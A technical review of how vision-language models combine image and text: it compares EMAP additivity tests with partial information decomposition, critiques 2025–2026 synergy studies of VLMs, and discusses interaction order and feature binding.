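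They first checked that EMAP lowers accuracy when a task requires combining the two inputs. In artificial data, the label was 1 if the dot product of two random vectors was positive and 0 otherwise, a rule that no additive score can capture. EMAP reduced a small neural network's accuracy from 99.0 per cent to 53.8 per cent, close to chance. They then tested LXMERT on VQAv2 and GQA, whose designers had tried to prevent answers based on the question alone. EMAP reduced its accuracy from 70.3 to 40.5 per cent on VQAv2 and from 60.3 to 41.0 per cent on GQA. This made it about as accurate as models that read only the question, which scored 44.3 and 41.1 per cent on the full test sets.

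### Seven tasks where interactions hardly mattered

The main experiment used seven tasks based on social media posts. Nobody had balanced the tasks' datasets to require both image and text. The table compares a linear model, which is additive by design, with the best of several models that can use interactions, before and after EMAP. The scores use different measures, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

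| Task | Linear model | Best interactive model | The same after EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: purpose of the post | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram: semiotic relation of picture and text | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram: contextual relation of picture and text | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: whether the picture shows or adds to the text | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit: which of two posts is more popular | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
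| Twitter: sentiment, about 600 posts | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, about 4,000 posts | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

In six of the seven tasks, removing the interactions lowered the score by at most 0.2 points. In the last row, the interactive model beat the linear one by 4.8 points but kept nearly all of that lead without its interactions, so the lead must have come from better use of each input separately. Comparing models is therefore not enough to show that one of them combines picture and text.

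In those six tasks, the model also chose the same label before and after EMAP in more than 95 per cent of cases. The exception is the Twitter task about how picture and text relate, where EMAP lowered the score by 2.4 points and changed 14.5 per cent of the labels. More labels, 24.5 per cent, changed when Hessel and Lee retrained the same model from a different random start.

These models differ greatly from current VLMs. The best one was a support vector machine (a classical classification method) in four tasks and a version of LXMERT in the other three. The support vector machine used features from separate, pretrained picture and text networks. All the models chose from a short list of labels instead of generating text. Most of the datasets were also small, with 600 to 4,000 posts, though the Reddit dataset had 87,000 pairs. Hessel and Lee suggest that the tasks may not need interactions,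 that learning interactions may take more data, or that the models processed each input too poorly to reveal useful interactions. They also warn that an EMAP result describes one model on one dataset, not what the task requires.

### Tests on newer models

The closest tests on newer models take away or shuffle one of the inputs instead of removing the interactions. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, tested three versions of Cambrian-1, a 2024 VLM with 8, 13 or 34 billion parameters, on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks and combined their answers by majority vote. They then replaced each picture with a random one from the same benchmark, or each question with a random one. Only four of the benchmarks required both inputs for the models to do much better than chance. With the wrong picture, the models still beat chance by 26 percentage points on GQA and by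 11 on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that the models depend little on the interaction between picture and question. That conclusion is too strong for two reasons. First, they apparently kept the answer options in place when they swapped the question, since in one example the model picks the right option for a picture under an unrelated question. The options are text too, so matching them to the picture may require an interaction. Second, shuffling leaves the model with only one informative input, so it doesn't measure how well the model does with both inputs but no interaction, as EMAP does.

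In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks without the pictures or videos. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy, and they often described images that they had never received. These percentages include lucky guesses. On a test with four options, a model that scores 50 per cent with pictures would keep half its accuracy by guessing at random without them. The prompt also affected accuracy, as GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess.

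How much a model's score drops without the image depends heavily on the benchmark. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions written to depend on the image, and open-weight models lost 34 to 61 percentage points on the easiest version when the image was removed. This test did not include closed models.

*INTER* (2025) measures interactions more directly, in InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2. It calculates a second difference from the model's outputs when given both the image and the text, each one alone, and neither. The average size of the interaction was above zero in every case, but this is weak evidence because the study averaged absolute values. Any departure from exact additivity, however small or useless, would give a positive result.

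EMAP would work on a current VLM if the researcher used the logits of the answer options in a multiple-choice test. A test with 500 questions would take 250,000 runs.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

When a model answers a question correctly without the picture, the picture may be useless, or it may also contain the answer. Accuracy scores can't distinguish these cases, but information theory offers a way to. It measures uncertainty in bits, and the toss of a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty. The uncertainty, or entropy, of an answer $Y$ is $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$. The mutual information $I(Y; V)$ is the average amount by which seeing the picture $V$ reduces that uncertainty, and $I(Y; T)$ is the same for the text $T$.

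Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the information that two sources give about a target into four parts. Redundancy $R$ is available from either source, unique information $U_V$ or $U_T$ from only one of them, and synergy $S$ only from both together. This is called partial information decomposition. The parts have to satisfy three equations:

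$$
\begin{aligned}
I(Y; V) &= R + U_V ,\\
I(Y; T) &= R + U_T ,\\
I(Y; V, T) &= R + U_V + U_T + S .
\end{aligned}
$$

The data determine the left-hand sides, but three equations can't determine four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives only the difference between synergy and redundancy:

$$S - R = I(Y; V, T) - I(Y; V) - I(Y; T) .$$

To calculate the individual parts, researchers have to define one of them, usually redundancy. Three standard cases show what the parts mean. In all three, each source is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

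- **Copy:** Both sources always have the same value, and the answer is that value. Either source gives the full bit, so $R = 1$ and the other parts are zero.
- **XOR:** The sources are independent, and the answer is 1 if they differ. Each source alone gives nothing, because the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Together they give the full bit, so $S = 1$.
- **AND:** The sources are independent, and the answer is 1 only if both are 1. The answer is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If one source is 0, the answer must be 0, and if it is 1, a full bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so each source alone gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

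For AND, the equations give $S - R$ = 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) points out that older measures give only this difference, so they don't show that AND has both synergy and redundancy. The two sources can share information about the answer even though they are independent, because a 0 in either one rules out a 1 as the answer.

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, give a definition that settles the split. They argue that redundancy and unique information should depend only on how each source relates to the answer, and not on how the sources combine. So they consider every joint distribution $Q$ that leaves the relation between $V$ and $Y$, and the relation between $T$ and $Y$, as they are. Synergy is the information that disappears in the least informative of these:

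$$S = I(Y; V, T) - \min_Q I_Q(Y; V, T) .$$

For XOR, all three variables can be independent under $Q$, because every *pair* of them is already independent. The minimum is therefore 0, and $S = 1$. For AND, the minimum is 0.311 bits, which gives $S = 0.5$ and $R = 0.311$.

The redundancy of AND depends on the definition. *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy* (Kolchinsky, 2019) lists its value under eight definitions. Three give 0.311 bits, and the rest range from 0 to 0.561. If the equations hold, the synergy is 0.189 bits higher than the redundancy, so the synergy could range from 0.189 to 0.75 bits. The highest value would require negative unique information, since each source gives only 0.311 bits in total.

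The definition matters in simpler cases too. Suppose the answer consists of two independent facts, one from the picture and one from the text. The picture and text seem to share nothing, but Williams and Beer's original measure assigns one bit of redundancy because both reduce the uncertainty about the answer by the same *amount*. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) is one of several papers that proposed a replacement. A synergy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition used to calculate it.

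### The red square in bits

Suppose a square and a circle are each red or blue, independently and with equal probability, and the question is about one of them, chosen at random. The right answer is equally likely to be red or blue, so its entropy is 1 bit.

The picture alone settles the answer when both shapes have the same colour, which happens half the time. Otherwise it leaves a full bit of uncertainty, since the question could be about either shape. It therefore gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. The question alone gives nothing, and both together give the full bit. Redundancy can't be greater than what the question gives, so it is zero, and the equations do the rest:

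| Case | First source alone | Second source alone | Both | $R$ | Unique | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red square (picture, question) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 (picture) | 0.5 |

Here the choice of definition makes no difference, as long as redundancy is never negative and never exceeds what either source gives.

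EMAP leads to the same split. Suppose a model gives the right colour a score of 2 and the wrong one 0. After EMAP, red still scores 2 when both shapes are red and 0 when both are blue, whichever question is asked. When the colours differ, red and blue both score 1, so the model has to guess. It now answers 75 per cent of the questions correctly, and it has to guess exactly when the picture alone doesn't determine the answer.

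A model's synergy can change when the pictures or questions change, even if the model works exactly as it did before. If the two shapes always have different colours, the picture alone gives no information about the answer, and the synergy rises to a full bit, as in XOR. The synergy falls to zero if every question is about the square, because the picture alone then gives the full bit.

### Why the two definitions can disagree

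Whether a function is additive depends on the scale of its output. Suppose the "yellow" table holds the log-odds of the model writing "yellow". Converted to probabilities, the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 0.95, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. The second photo now lowers the probability by 7 percentage points for the banana question and by 23 for the car question, so there is an interaction even though the model hasn't changed. For this reason, *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), which predicts the survival of brain tumour patients from tissue images and gene activity, measures interactions on the logarithm of the risk. Converting the logarithm to the risk itself requires an exponential function, which would add interactions that the network hadn't learned.

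Synergy is a property of a probability distribution over pictures, texts and answers. It doesn't depend on a scale, because renaming the answers leaves the mutual information unchanged. Synergy describes the task if $Y$ is the correct answer, and the model's behaviour on those inputs if $Y$ is the model's output. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) applies the decomposition to the decisions of 20 VLMs.

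The AND function shows that a task can have synergy even if EMAP does not reduce accuracy. If a model's score is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, EMAP's additive scores are −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, these scores still classify all four cases correctly, although the task has 0.5 bits of synergy. The small losses in Hessel and Lee's seven tasks are therefore not evidence that the tasks had no synergy.

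A model's inputs can also interact without any synergy. Suppose a model gives a high score only if the photo shows a dog and the caption mentions one, and every photo in the collection has a matching caption. Either input alone then determines the score, so all the information is redundant and the synergy is zero. EMAP detects the interaction because it also runs the model on mismatched pairs, such as a dog photo with the caption "cat".

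The two definitions agree best on tasks like XOR. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* that combining the predictions of separate picture and text models works badly when most examples need synergy. Hessel and Lee note that additive scores can reproduce all 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one picture bit and one text bit except XOR and its opposite. They also tried more than five million random logical functions of three picture bits and three text bits, and additive scores reproduced none of them perfectly.

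Neither definition says how many neurons work together. Two neurons are enough for XOR,

$$\max(0,\, v + t) - 2\max(0,\, v + t - 1),$$

which has a full bit of synergy, while a model can spread an additive score over thousands of neurons. Both definitions also treat the whole picture as one variable and the whole text as another, so they can't detect a joint effect of three or more neurons or tokens.

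## How much of a model's answer depends on synergy

Two 2026 studies estimated the synergy between pictures and text in trained VLMs and got very different results. Xiu and colleagues found that synergy accounts for much of the information behind many models' answers, and that on some tests the more accurate models have more of it. Wu, Zhang and Zhou, in *How Vision Becomes Language*, found little synergy at any layer of two LLaVA models and concluded that these models translate the picture into language and then decide in language. Both studies split information into redundancy, unique information and synergy, but they took their two sources of information from different places in the model.

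### Synergy between a model's inputs

Xiu and colleagues tested 26 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Their two sources were the picture and the text as they enter the language model, each averaged into a single vector. The target was the model's probability distribution over the answer options, so a confident wrong answer counted as much as a confident right one. They replaced one source with noise to see what the model would answer from the other. When the total probability of the answer options was too low, they treated all the options as equally likely. They then estimated the four parts with small neural networks, using an existing method called BATCH.

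The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models. The last column compares synergy with the accuracy a model loses without the picture.

| Benchmark | Synergy and accuracy | Language-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and loss without the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general questions) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE (is an object in the picture?) | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot (relations between objects) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
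| PMC-VQA (medical pictures) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Synergy made up a larger share of the information on MMBench and POPE than on the other two benchmarks, where language-unique information dominated. Model families also differed consistently. On MMBench, where four answer options allow at most 2 bits of information, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 1.11 bits of synergy and Gemma3-4B had 0.17. The effect of model size was less consistent. Between the 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2.5, the synergy share on MMBench and POPE rose by 36.8 percentage points and accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the synergy share fell by 6.3 points while accuracy rose slightly.

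Xiu and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer to see where synergy arises. It gave usable results for four of the six models they tried. Synergy typically peaked in the middle-to-late layers, weakened, and then jumped at the last layer. Language-unique information peaked just before the end and dropped at the last layer, except in InternVL3-2B. They describe the final jump in synergy as a decisive fusion of the modalities. The lens may account for much of this jump, because it works best on late layers. If an intermediate vector doesn't yet point towards the option letters, it falls below the probability threshold and counts as carrying no information.

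The same concern applies to their result on training. They retrained LLaVA-1.5 and saved four checkpoints from each stage. Synergy stayed near zero in the first stage, when only the connector was trained, and grew in the second, when the language model was trained on questions about pictures. But language-unique information was also near zero in the first stage, even though the frozen language model could already answer questions in text. The early checkpoints may have put too little probability on the option letters. In that case, some of the growth in synergy reflects the model learning the answer format.

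### Little synergy inside LLaVA

Wu and colleagues measured the sources inside the model instead. At each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, they averaged the vectors of all image tokens into one source and the vectors of all question tokens into the other. They used six types of question from GQA, with at least 900 correctly answered examples of each. They describe the target as the correct answer in some places and as its logit in others.

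Vision-unique information was highest in the first layers and then declined. Language-unique information dipped around layer 13 and rose steeply from about layer 19. The two models followed very similar curves, with an average correlation of 0.96. These are the values for LLaVA-1.5 at the last layer, in bits:

| Type of question | Redundant | Language-unique | Vision-unique | Synergy | Synergy's share |
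|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | 1.13 | 14.18 | 2.01 | 1.71 | 9.0% |
| Choose a category | 7.74 | 15.40 | 5.31 | 3.54 | 11.1% |
| Choose a relation | 0.13 | 18.83 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 3.2% |
| Compare attributes | 0.22 | 24.54 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 3.2% |
| Logic about objects | 0.07 | 12.62 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 2.6% |
| Name an attribute | 0.03 | 22.70 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 2.5% |

Language-unique information makes up about 82 per cent on average. The abstract puts synergy below 2 per cent, but the table gives 2.5 to 11.1 per cent, which is small but not negligible.

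### The red square after the question has been read

Both results could be true, because synergy depends on where the sources are measured. In the earlier example of the coloured square and circle, measuring the picture and the question at the input gives 0.5 bits of vision-unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

Now suppose that a few layers later the word "square" has attended to the picture and stored "red" in its own vector. That vector alone now gives the full bit. The image tokens still give 0.5 bits, because copying information out of them doesn't remove it. Both together still give 1 bit. The equations then become

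$$R + U_L = 1, \qquad R + U_V = 0.5, \qquad R + U_V + U_L + S = 1 .$$

Subtracting the first from the last leaves $U_V + S = 0$. Neither part can be negative, so both are zero, and the rest follows:

| Where the sources are measured | Redundant | Vision-unique | Language-unique | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After "square" has read the picture | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

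The synergy has disappeared because the model has already combined the picture and the question. The result is stored at a text position, so the decomposition counts it as language information. On this reading, Xiu and colleagues measured how much the answer depends on combining the inputs, while Wu and colleagues measured how much combining remained.

This reconciliation is an inference that neither study tested. The patching experiments on spatial relations support the mechanism behind it, since the answer was already in the question tokens by the middle layers, in LLaVA-1.5-7B as well as in newer models. Wu and colleagues' results fit less well. In the example, half of the information is synergy before the question tokens receive information from the image, so synergy should start high and fall, but Wu and colleagues report that it stayed below 15 per cent at every layer, including the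 first.

### What the knockout changed

Wu and colleagues tested their account by blocking attention from the question tokens to the image tokens in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that, in the last layer, vision-unique information would rise because it is trapped in the image tokens, synergy would rise because the model has to combine the sources later, and the total would rise because this is less efficient. The table gives the changes in per cent.

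| Type of question | Vision-unique | Language-unique | Synergy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a relation | +18.1 | +7.7 | +25.9 | +8.6 |
| Logic about objects | +7.7 | +3.8 | +9.8 | +4.1 |
| Name an attribute | 0 | +9.5 | +25.2 | +10.0 |
| Compare attributes | −86.3 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Choose an attribute | +6.0 | −3.3 | −5.0 | −2.1 |
| Choose a category | +4.5 | −2.7 | −3.9 | −0.9 |

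All three predictions held for two of the six types of question, and none held for comparing attributes. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak effects in the last two rows to redundancy, which gives the model other ways to get the same information. Some of the changes are also tiny in absolute terms, such as the 86.3 per cent fall, which is from 0.08 to 0.01 bits. For choosing a category, the paper gives the intact model's synergy as 3.30 bits in one table and 3.50 in another, and this discrepancy is larger than the change the knockout caused.

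The column for language-unique information is the strongest evidence against the idea that this information came from the picture through the question tokens. If it had, blocking that route should have removed most of it. In the red square example, the word "square" would again give no information about the colour. Instead, language-unique information rose for three types of question and fell by at most 3.3 per cent for the others. Either the picture's content reached the question through other tokens, or the 82 per cent is mostly something other than translated visual information.

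### Values that are too large

The totals in Wu and colleagues' table run from about 14 to 32 bits. An answer chosen from 4,000 equally likely words carries 12 bits, and 900 questions that all had different answers would carry 9.8. No source can give more information about an answer than the answer contains. If the target is a logit instead, that limit doesn't apply, but their formula for two Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with correlation $\rho$,

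$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - \rho^2),$$

reaches 20 bits only if the correlation is within a trillionth of 1. Wu and colleagues themselves advise caution about the absolute values, so the figures are best read as relative.

Even the relative sizes depend on several approximations. Averaging the image tokens can blur which shape had which colour, although Wu and colleagues report similar curves with other pooling methods. They then compressed the vectors, used a trained network to make their distributions Gaussian, and calculated information from correlations. The compressed vectors keep their information about the answer only if the network transforms them separately from the answer, but the appendix describes networks that transform the two together.

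A calculation from correlations also misses the kind of synergy that matters most here. In the red square example at the input, with red as +1 and blue as −1, the average colour of the two shapes has a squared correlation of 0.5 with the answer, so the formula correctly gives 0.5 bits for the picture. The choice of question has no correlation with the answer, and adding it to the picture doesn't improve a linear prediction. The formula therefore gives 0.5 bits for both sources together and zero synergy, but the true values are 1 bit and 0.5 bits. The transformation to Gaussian form could help in principle, but making each source jointly Gaussian with the answer doesn't make all three variables jointly Gaussian. The missed synergy would explain why Wu and colleagues found so little even in the first layers.

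The redundancy rule is another problem. They define redundancy as the smaller of the two amounts that the sources give separately:

$$R = \min\{I(Y;V),\, I(Y;T)\} .$$

Under this rule, the source that gives less information has no unique information. If the picture gives 3 bits and the question gives 15, redundancy is 3 bits and vision-unique information is 0. But in the table, both unique parts are above zero for five of the six question types, so the values can't come from applying the rule once. Like Williams and Beer's original measure, the rule also compares only amounts of information, so it can count different facts as shared.

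### What the noise removes

Xiu and colleagues avoid this rule by using Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, but their noise creates a different difficulty. When noise replaces the text, the question disappears along with the answer options and the instruction to reply with a letter. The model has a picture but no task. In an example that they give for four models, the picture alone left each of the four options at 25 per cent. If that is typical, the picture alone gives no information, redundancy and vision-unique information are both zero, and what remains is

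$$S = I(Y; V, T) - I(Y; T) .$$

This is everything the picture adds to the text. In the red square example, it would make the synergy at the input 1 bit, because it would also count the 0.5 bits that the picture gives by itself as synergy.

Xiu and colleagues find that redundancy and vision-unique information are small throughout, apart from some redundancy on POPE. Their synergy is therefore close to a measure of how much the picture contributes. Its correlation with the loss from removing the picture is then less surprising, since both quantities compare the model with and without the picture. The small values also weaken one of their checks, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had exactly 1.112 bits of synergy on MMBench under all three ways of pooling the input vectors. If the picture alone provides no information about the answer, the pooled vectors can hardly affect the result.

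The theory also requires the answer from text alone to be an average over the pictures that could go with that text, and a run with noise needn't match that average. In one of Xiu and colleagues' examples, the question is which state a map highlights. Gemma3-4B strongly favoured Vermont from the text alone and correctly chose Massachusetts once it had the picture, yet the estimated synergy was zero. Xiu and colleagues interpret this as the picture overriding a language bias without fusion. A simpler explanation is that the model was about equally confident both times, and the estimate compares only the amounts of information, not which answers they support.

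### The same estimator on more models

*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (June 2026) applied BATCH and the same kind of noise to 20 VLMs on six benchmarks and reproduced the main pattern. Synergy had a rank correlation with accuracy of at least 0.72 on MMBench, POPE and MMStar (which was designed to require the picture), but only 0.35 to 0.40 on Reefknot, PMC-VQA and the exam questions of MMMU. The result therefore holds for more models and questions, but this replication can't reveal errors that both studies share.

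The answer to a POPE question is yes or no, so it carries at most 1 bit, but the four reported parts add up to more than 1 bit for 16 of the 20 models, with a maximum of 1.38. These estimates are much closer to the possible range than Wu and colleagues' estimates, but they are not exact.

The accuracy figures also show that a model can be confident from the text alone and still often be wrong, so language-unique information shouldn't be equated with knowledge. On PMC-VQA, Gemma3-4B had 1.86 bits of this information, close to the maximum of 2, but it answered only 43.2 per cent of the questions correctly without the picture.

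The main experiments in the June study used models that also process sound. The researchers kept the question and replaced only the sound or the video with noise, so the model always had a task. On questions meant to require both sound and video, such as whether the violin is playing the higher pitch, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had 1.42 bits of video-unique information, 0.65 bits of audio-unique information and only 0.32 bits of synergy. Without the sound, its accuracy fell from 62 to 58 per cent. The lower synergy is what one would expect if much of the synergy in the other experiments came from removing the question, although those experiments combined pictures and text rather than sound and video.

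Synergy estimates may still be useful for training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 MMBench questions. They tripled the weight of 389 questions where the picture and text together made the model much more certain but estimated synergy was low, and halved the weight of 746 where the model relied heavily on the text. Accuracy on MMStar rose to 64.3 per cent, compared with 62.0 with equal weights and 63.0 when they chose questions by how much the picture reduced the model's uncertainty. Estimated synergy on MMStar rose from 1.20 to 1.36 bits. The same procedure lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy on MMStar from 56.2 to 54.3 per cent, so the procedure seems to need a model that already uses pictures well.

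### Synergy from mismatched pictures

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPID*, avoid both noise and a separately trained estimator. They studied 22 VLMs on 14 benchmarks, using the vector at the last input position. For each model, they found the 128 main directions of the image and text vectors together and removed them from that vector. They then measured how well the remainder separates questions with different correct answers, and compared the result for the right pictures with the average over $K$ rounds of shuffled pictures:

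$$S = I_{\text{matched}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} I_{\text{mismatched}}^{(k)} .$$

A language model sorted the questions by what they require. The table shows vision-unique information and synergy, each divided by the total information in the last position's vector, and how many percentage points accuracy drops when a blank picture replaces the real one.

| What the question requires | Vision-unique | Synergy | Accuracy lost |
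|---|---|---|---|
| Text is enough | 1.15 | 2.24 | 3.9 |
| Text suggests an answer | 1.17 | 3.27 | 19.3 |
| Looking at the picture | 1.34 | 3.56 | 35.4 |
| Combining facts from both | 1.13 | 3.55 | 28.9 |

Synergy is higher when the image is needed, but it is no higher for questions that combine facts from the image and the text than for questions whose answer is in the image alone. Even for the latter, a model must use the question to find the relevant part of the image.

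However, synergy alone is more than twice the total in every row, even for questions that don't need the picture, so the figures can't be read as parts of a whole. This can happen because Kim and colleagues measure each group of directions separately and rescale the vectors each time, so removing the dominant directions can make differences between answers stand out more. Their synergy is therefore an index and can't be compared with the values in bits from the other studies. It also predicts behaviour only slightly better than the undivided total. Across 308 model-benchmark pairs, synergy has a rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy and 0.73 with the loss from removing the picture, compared with 0.82 and 0.70 for the total.

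The index depends on the picture matching the question. For InternVL3-8B on MMBench, the information outside the main directions was 0.415 with the matching picture, 0.032 with another picture from the same category of question, and 0.015 with a blank one. But a wrong picture also removes information that the right picture gives without the text. If every question is about the square, for example, the true synergy is zero, yet shuffling the pictures would still ruin the answers, and the index could be high.

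## Whether combining picture and text requires high-order interactions

Measures of synergy leave open how many neurons, features or tokens have to act together. One argument holds that many of them must:

1. A coherent answer about a picture depends on the picture and the text jointly.
2. The model represents the two separately.
3. Single features and pairs of features therefore can't connect them, so something of higher order must.
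4. High-order correlations among neurons and layers therefore explain why the answers are coherent.

Step 1 is true of questions such as "What colour is the square?", but not of every question. A model can answer that a banana is yellow without the picture, and EMAP hardly lowered the scores on most of Hessel and Lee's social media tasks. Step 2 is only partly true. CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions, but image tokens in many VLMs resemble words in context from the first layer on.

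Step 3 doesn't follow even if the first two steps are true. Suppose red has one direction for pictures and an unrelated one for text. A single neuron that computes $\max(0,\, v + t - 1)$ can take $v$ from the first direction and $t$ from the second. It is active only when both are present, so it computes an interaction between two features.

### Counting orders

The order of an interaction is the number of variables that act jointly, so it depends on what the variables are. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) gives an exact definition for variables that are either +1 or −1. There is only one way to write a function of such variables as a sum of products,

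$$f(x) = \sum_{S} c_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i ,$$

and its order is the number of variables in the largest product whose coefficient $c_S$ isn't zero. For example, $2 + x_1 - 3x_1x_2$ has order two.

If the whole picture is one variable and the whole text is the other, no interaction can have an order above two. The phrase "high-order interactions between the modalities" therefore has no definite meaning unless the author specifies whether the variables are patches and words, vector entries or neurons.

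CLIP's score is the sum $\sum_k x_k y_k$, where $x_k$ is an entry of the image vector and $y_k$ an entry of the text vector. Each product has two factors, so the score has order two in these entries, however many there are. The order can be much higher in terms of patches and words, because every $x_k$ depends on all the patches.

Some researchers instead use "order" to mean the number of other inputs present while two inputs interact, as in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). An interaction of order 20 in that sense is still between two inputs.

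### A third-order question in two steps

The red square example shows how much depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the square and the circle are side by side. Let $l$ and $r$ be the colours on the left and right, with +1 for red and −1 for blue. Let $p$ be +1 if the square is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and let $q$ be +1 if the question is about the square and −1 if it is about the circle. The right answer is

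$$y = \frac{l + r}{2} + q\,p\,\frac{l - r}{2} .$$

If both shapes have the same colour, the second term is zero and the answer is that colour. If the colours differ, the first term is zero and the product $qp$ determines which side's colour to report. The highest-order terms, $qpl$ and $qpr$, have three factors, so the function is third-order. The closest approximation without them is $(l + r)/2$, which gives no answer when the colours differ, so this task requires joint effects of three variables.

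But they disappear if the variables are the colour of the square, $s$, and the colour of the circle, $c$. The same answer is then $(s + c)/2 + q\,(s - c)/2$, which has order two.

Even with the original variables, no part of the model has to multiply more than two variables at once. One part can compute $z = qp$, the side to look at, and a later part can use it to compute $(l + r)/2 + z\,(l - r)/2$. Gandikota and colleagues found a similar two-step process in Qwen3-VL-8B, where some attention heads store the location of the matching panel and others use it to fetch the letter.

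A single attention head can also do both steps. Without the softmax, which turns scores into weights, what a text position $i$ receives from an image position $j$ is

$$(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j)\,\mathbf{v}_j .$$

Attention from text to image multiplies a query from the text by a key and a value from the image, so it has order three in the activations. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* calls a single attention layer naturally second-order because the paper counts only the score $\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j$. Counting tokens instead of activations also gives order two, because the key and the value come from the same image token. The softmax raises the order further, since its denominator includes every other position the head can attend to.

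Stacking layers quickly raises the order of interactions among inputs. If each layer multiplies three quantities from the layer below, two layers can produce products of nine factors, and three layers can produce products of 27. This happens in every transformer, including those that process only text and those that answer badly. High-order interactions therefore can't by themselves explain why a VLM's answers fit the picture.

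### Binding colours to shapes

The strongest challenge to a low-order account is binding, which means keeping track of which features belong to the same object. A model that represented a picture only by adding up feature vectors couldn't do this, because

$$(\textbf{red} + \textbf{square}) + (\textbf{blue} + \textbf{circle}) = (\textbf{blue} + \textbf{square}) + (\textbf{red} + \textbf{circle}) .$$

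People make such mistakes too. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) summarises the psychologist Anne Treisman's theory that people bind features by attending to one location at a time, and may swap the colours of two shapes if they don't.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models always detected a green circle among red circles, even with 50 of them. They did worse when the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, where only the combination of colour and shape identifies it. Accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and fell substantially as more were added.

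In scenes of 10 to 15 shapes, the models' descriptions contained more errors when more of the shapes shared features, so the number of objects wasn't the only cause. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle may report a yellow X. GPT-4v listed all the features in a puzzle correctly in 85 per cent of cases when three pairs of shapes were in one image, and in every case when each pair had its own image.

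Those models are now old, but newer ones still make binding errors. *InstaBind-Lite* (2026) tests whether models assign an attribute to the wrong one of several similar objects in a crowded scene. The average misbinding rate was 19.8 per cent for five open-source models and 7.6 per cent for two commercial ones.

Campbell and colleagues point out that a model with a dedicated code for every combination of features, such as "green L", would have no reason to mix features up. Binding errors therefore suggest that models reuse one code for green and one for L. If so, models also reach their correct answers without dedicated codes for whole combinations.

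Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with pictures of single letters in four shapes and four colours. They compared the similarities between the model's vectors with two ideal patterns. The correlation was 0.93 for the pattern with reusable codes for colour and shape, and 0.63 for the pattern with a separate code for each combination. The two ideal patterns themselves have a correlation of 0.63, if reusable codes give a similarity of 1 for the same combination, 0.5 for one shared feature and 0 for none. The model's 0.63 is therefore not evidence that it mixes the two kinds of code.

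### Binding by position

If a model reuses its codes for colours and shapes across objects, something else has to link each object's colour to its shape. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (*Visual symbolic mechanisms*, 2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B uses position to do this. They gave the model a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one, and had it describe the remaining one. Using causal patching, they identified heads in layers 18 to 21 that compute the remaining object's position, followed by heads in layers 21 to 27 that retrieve its features from that position.

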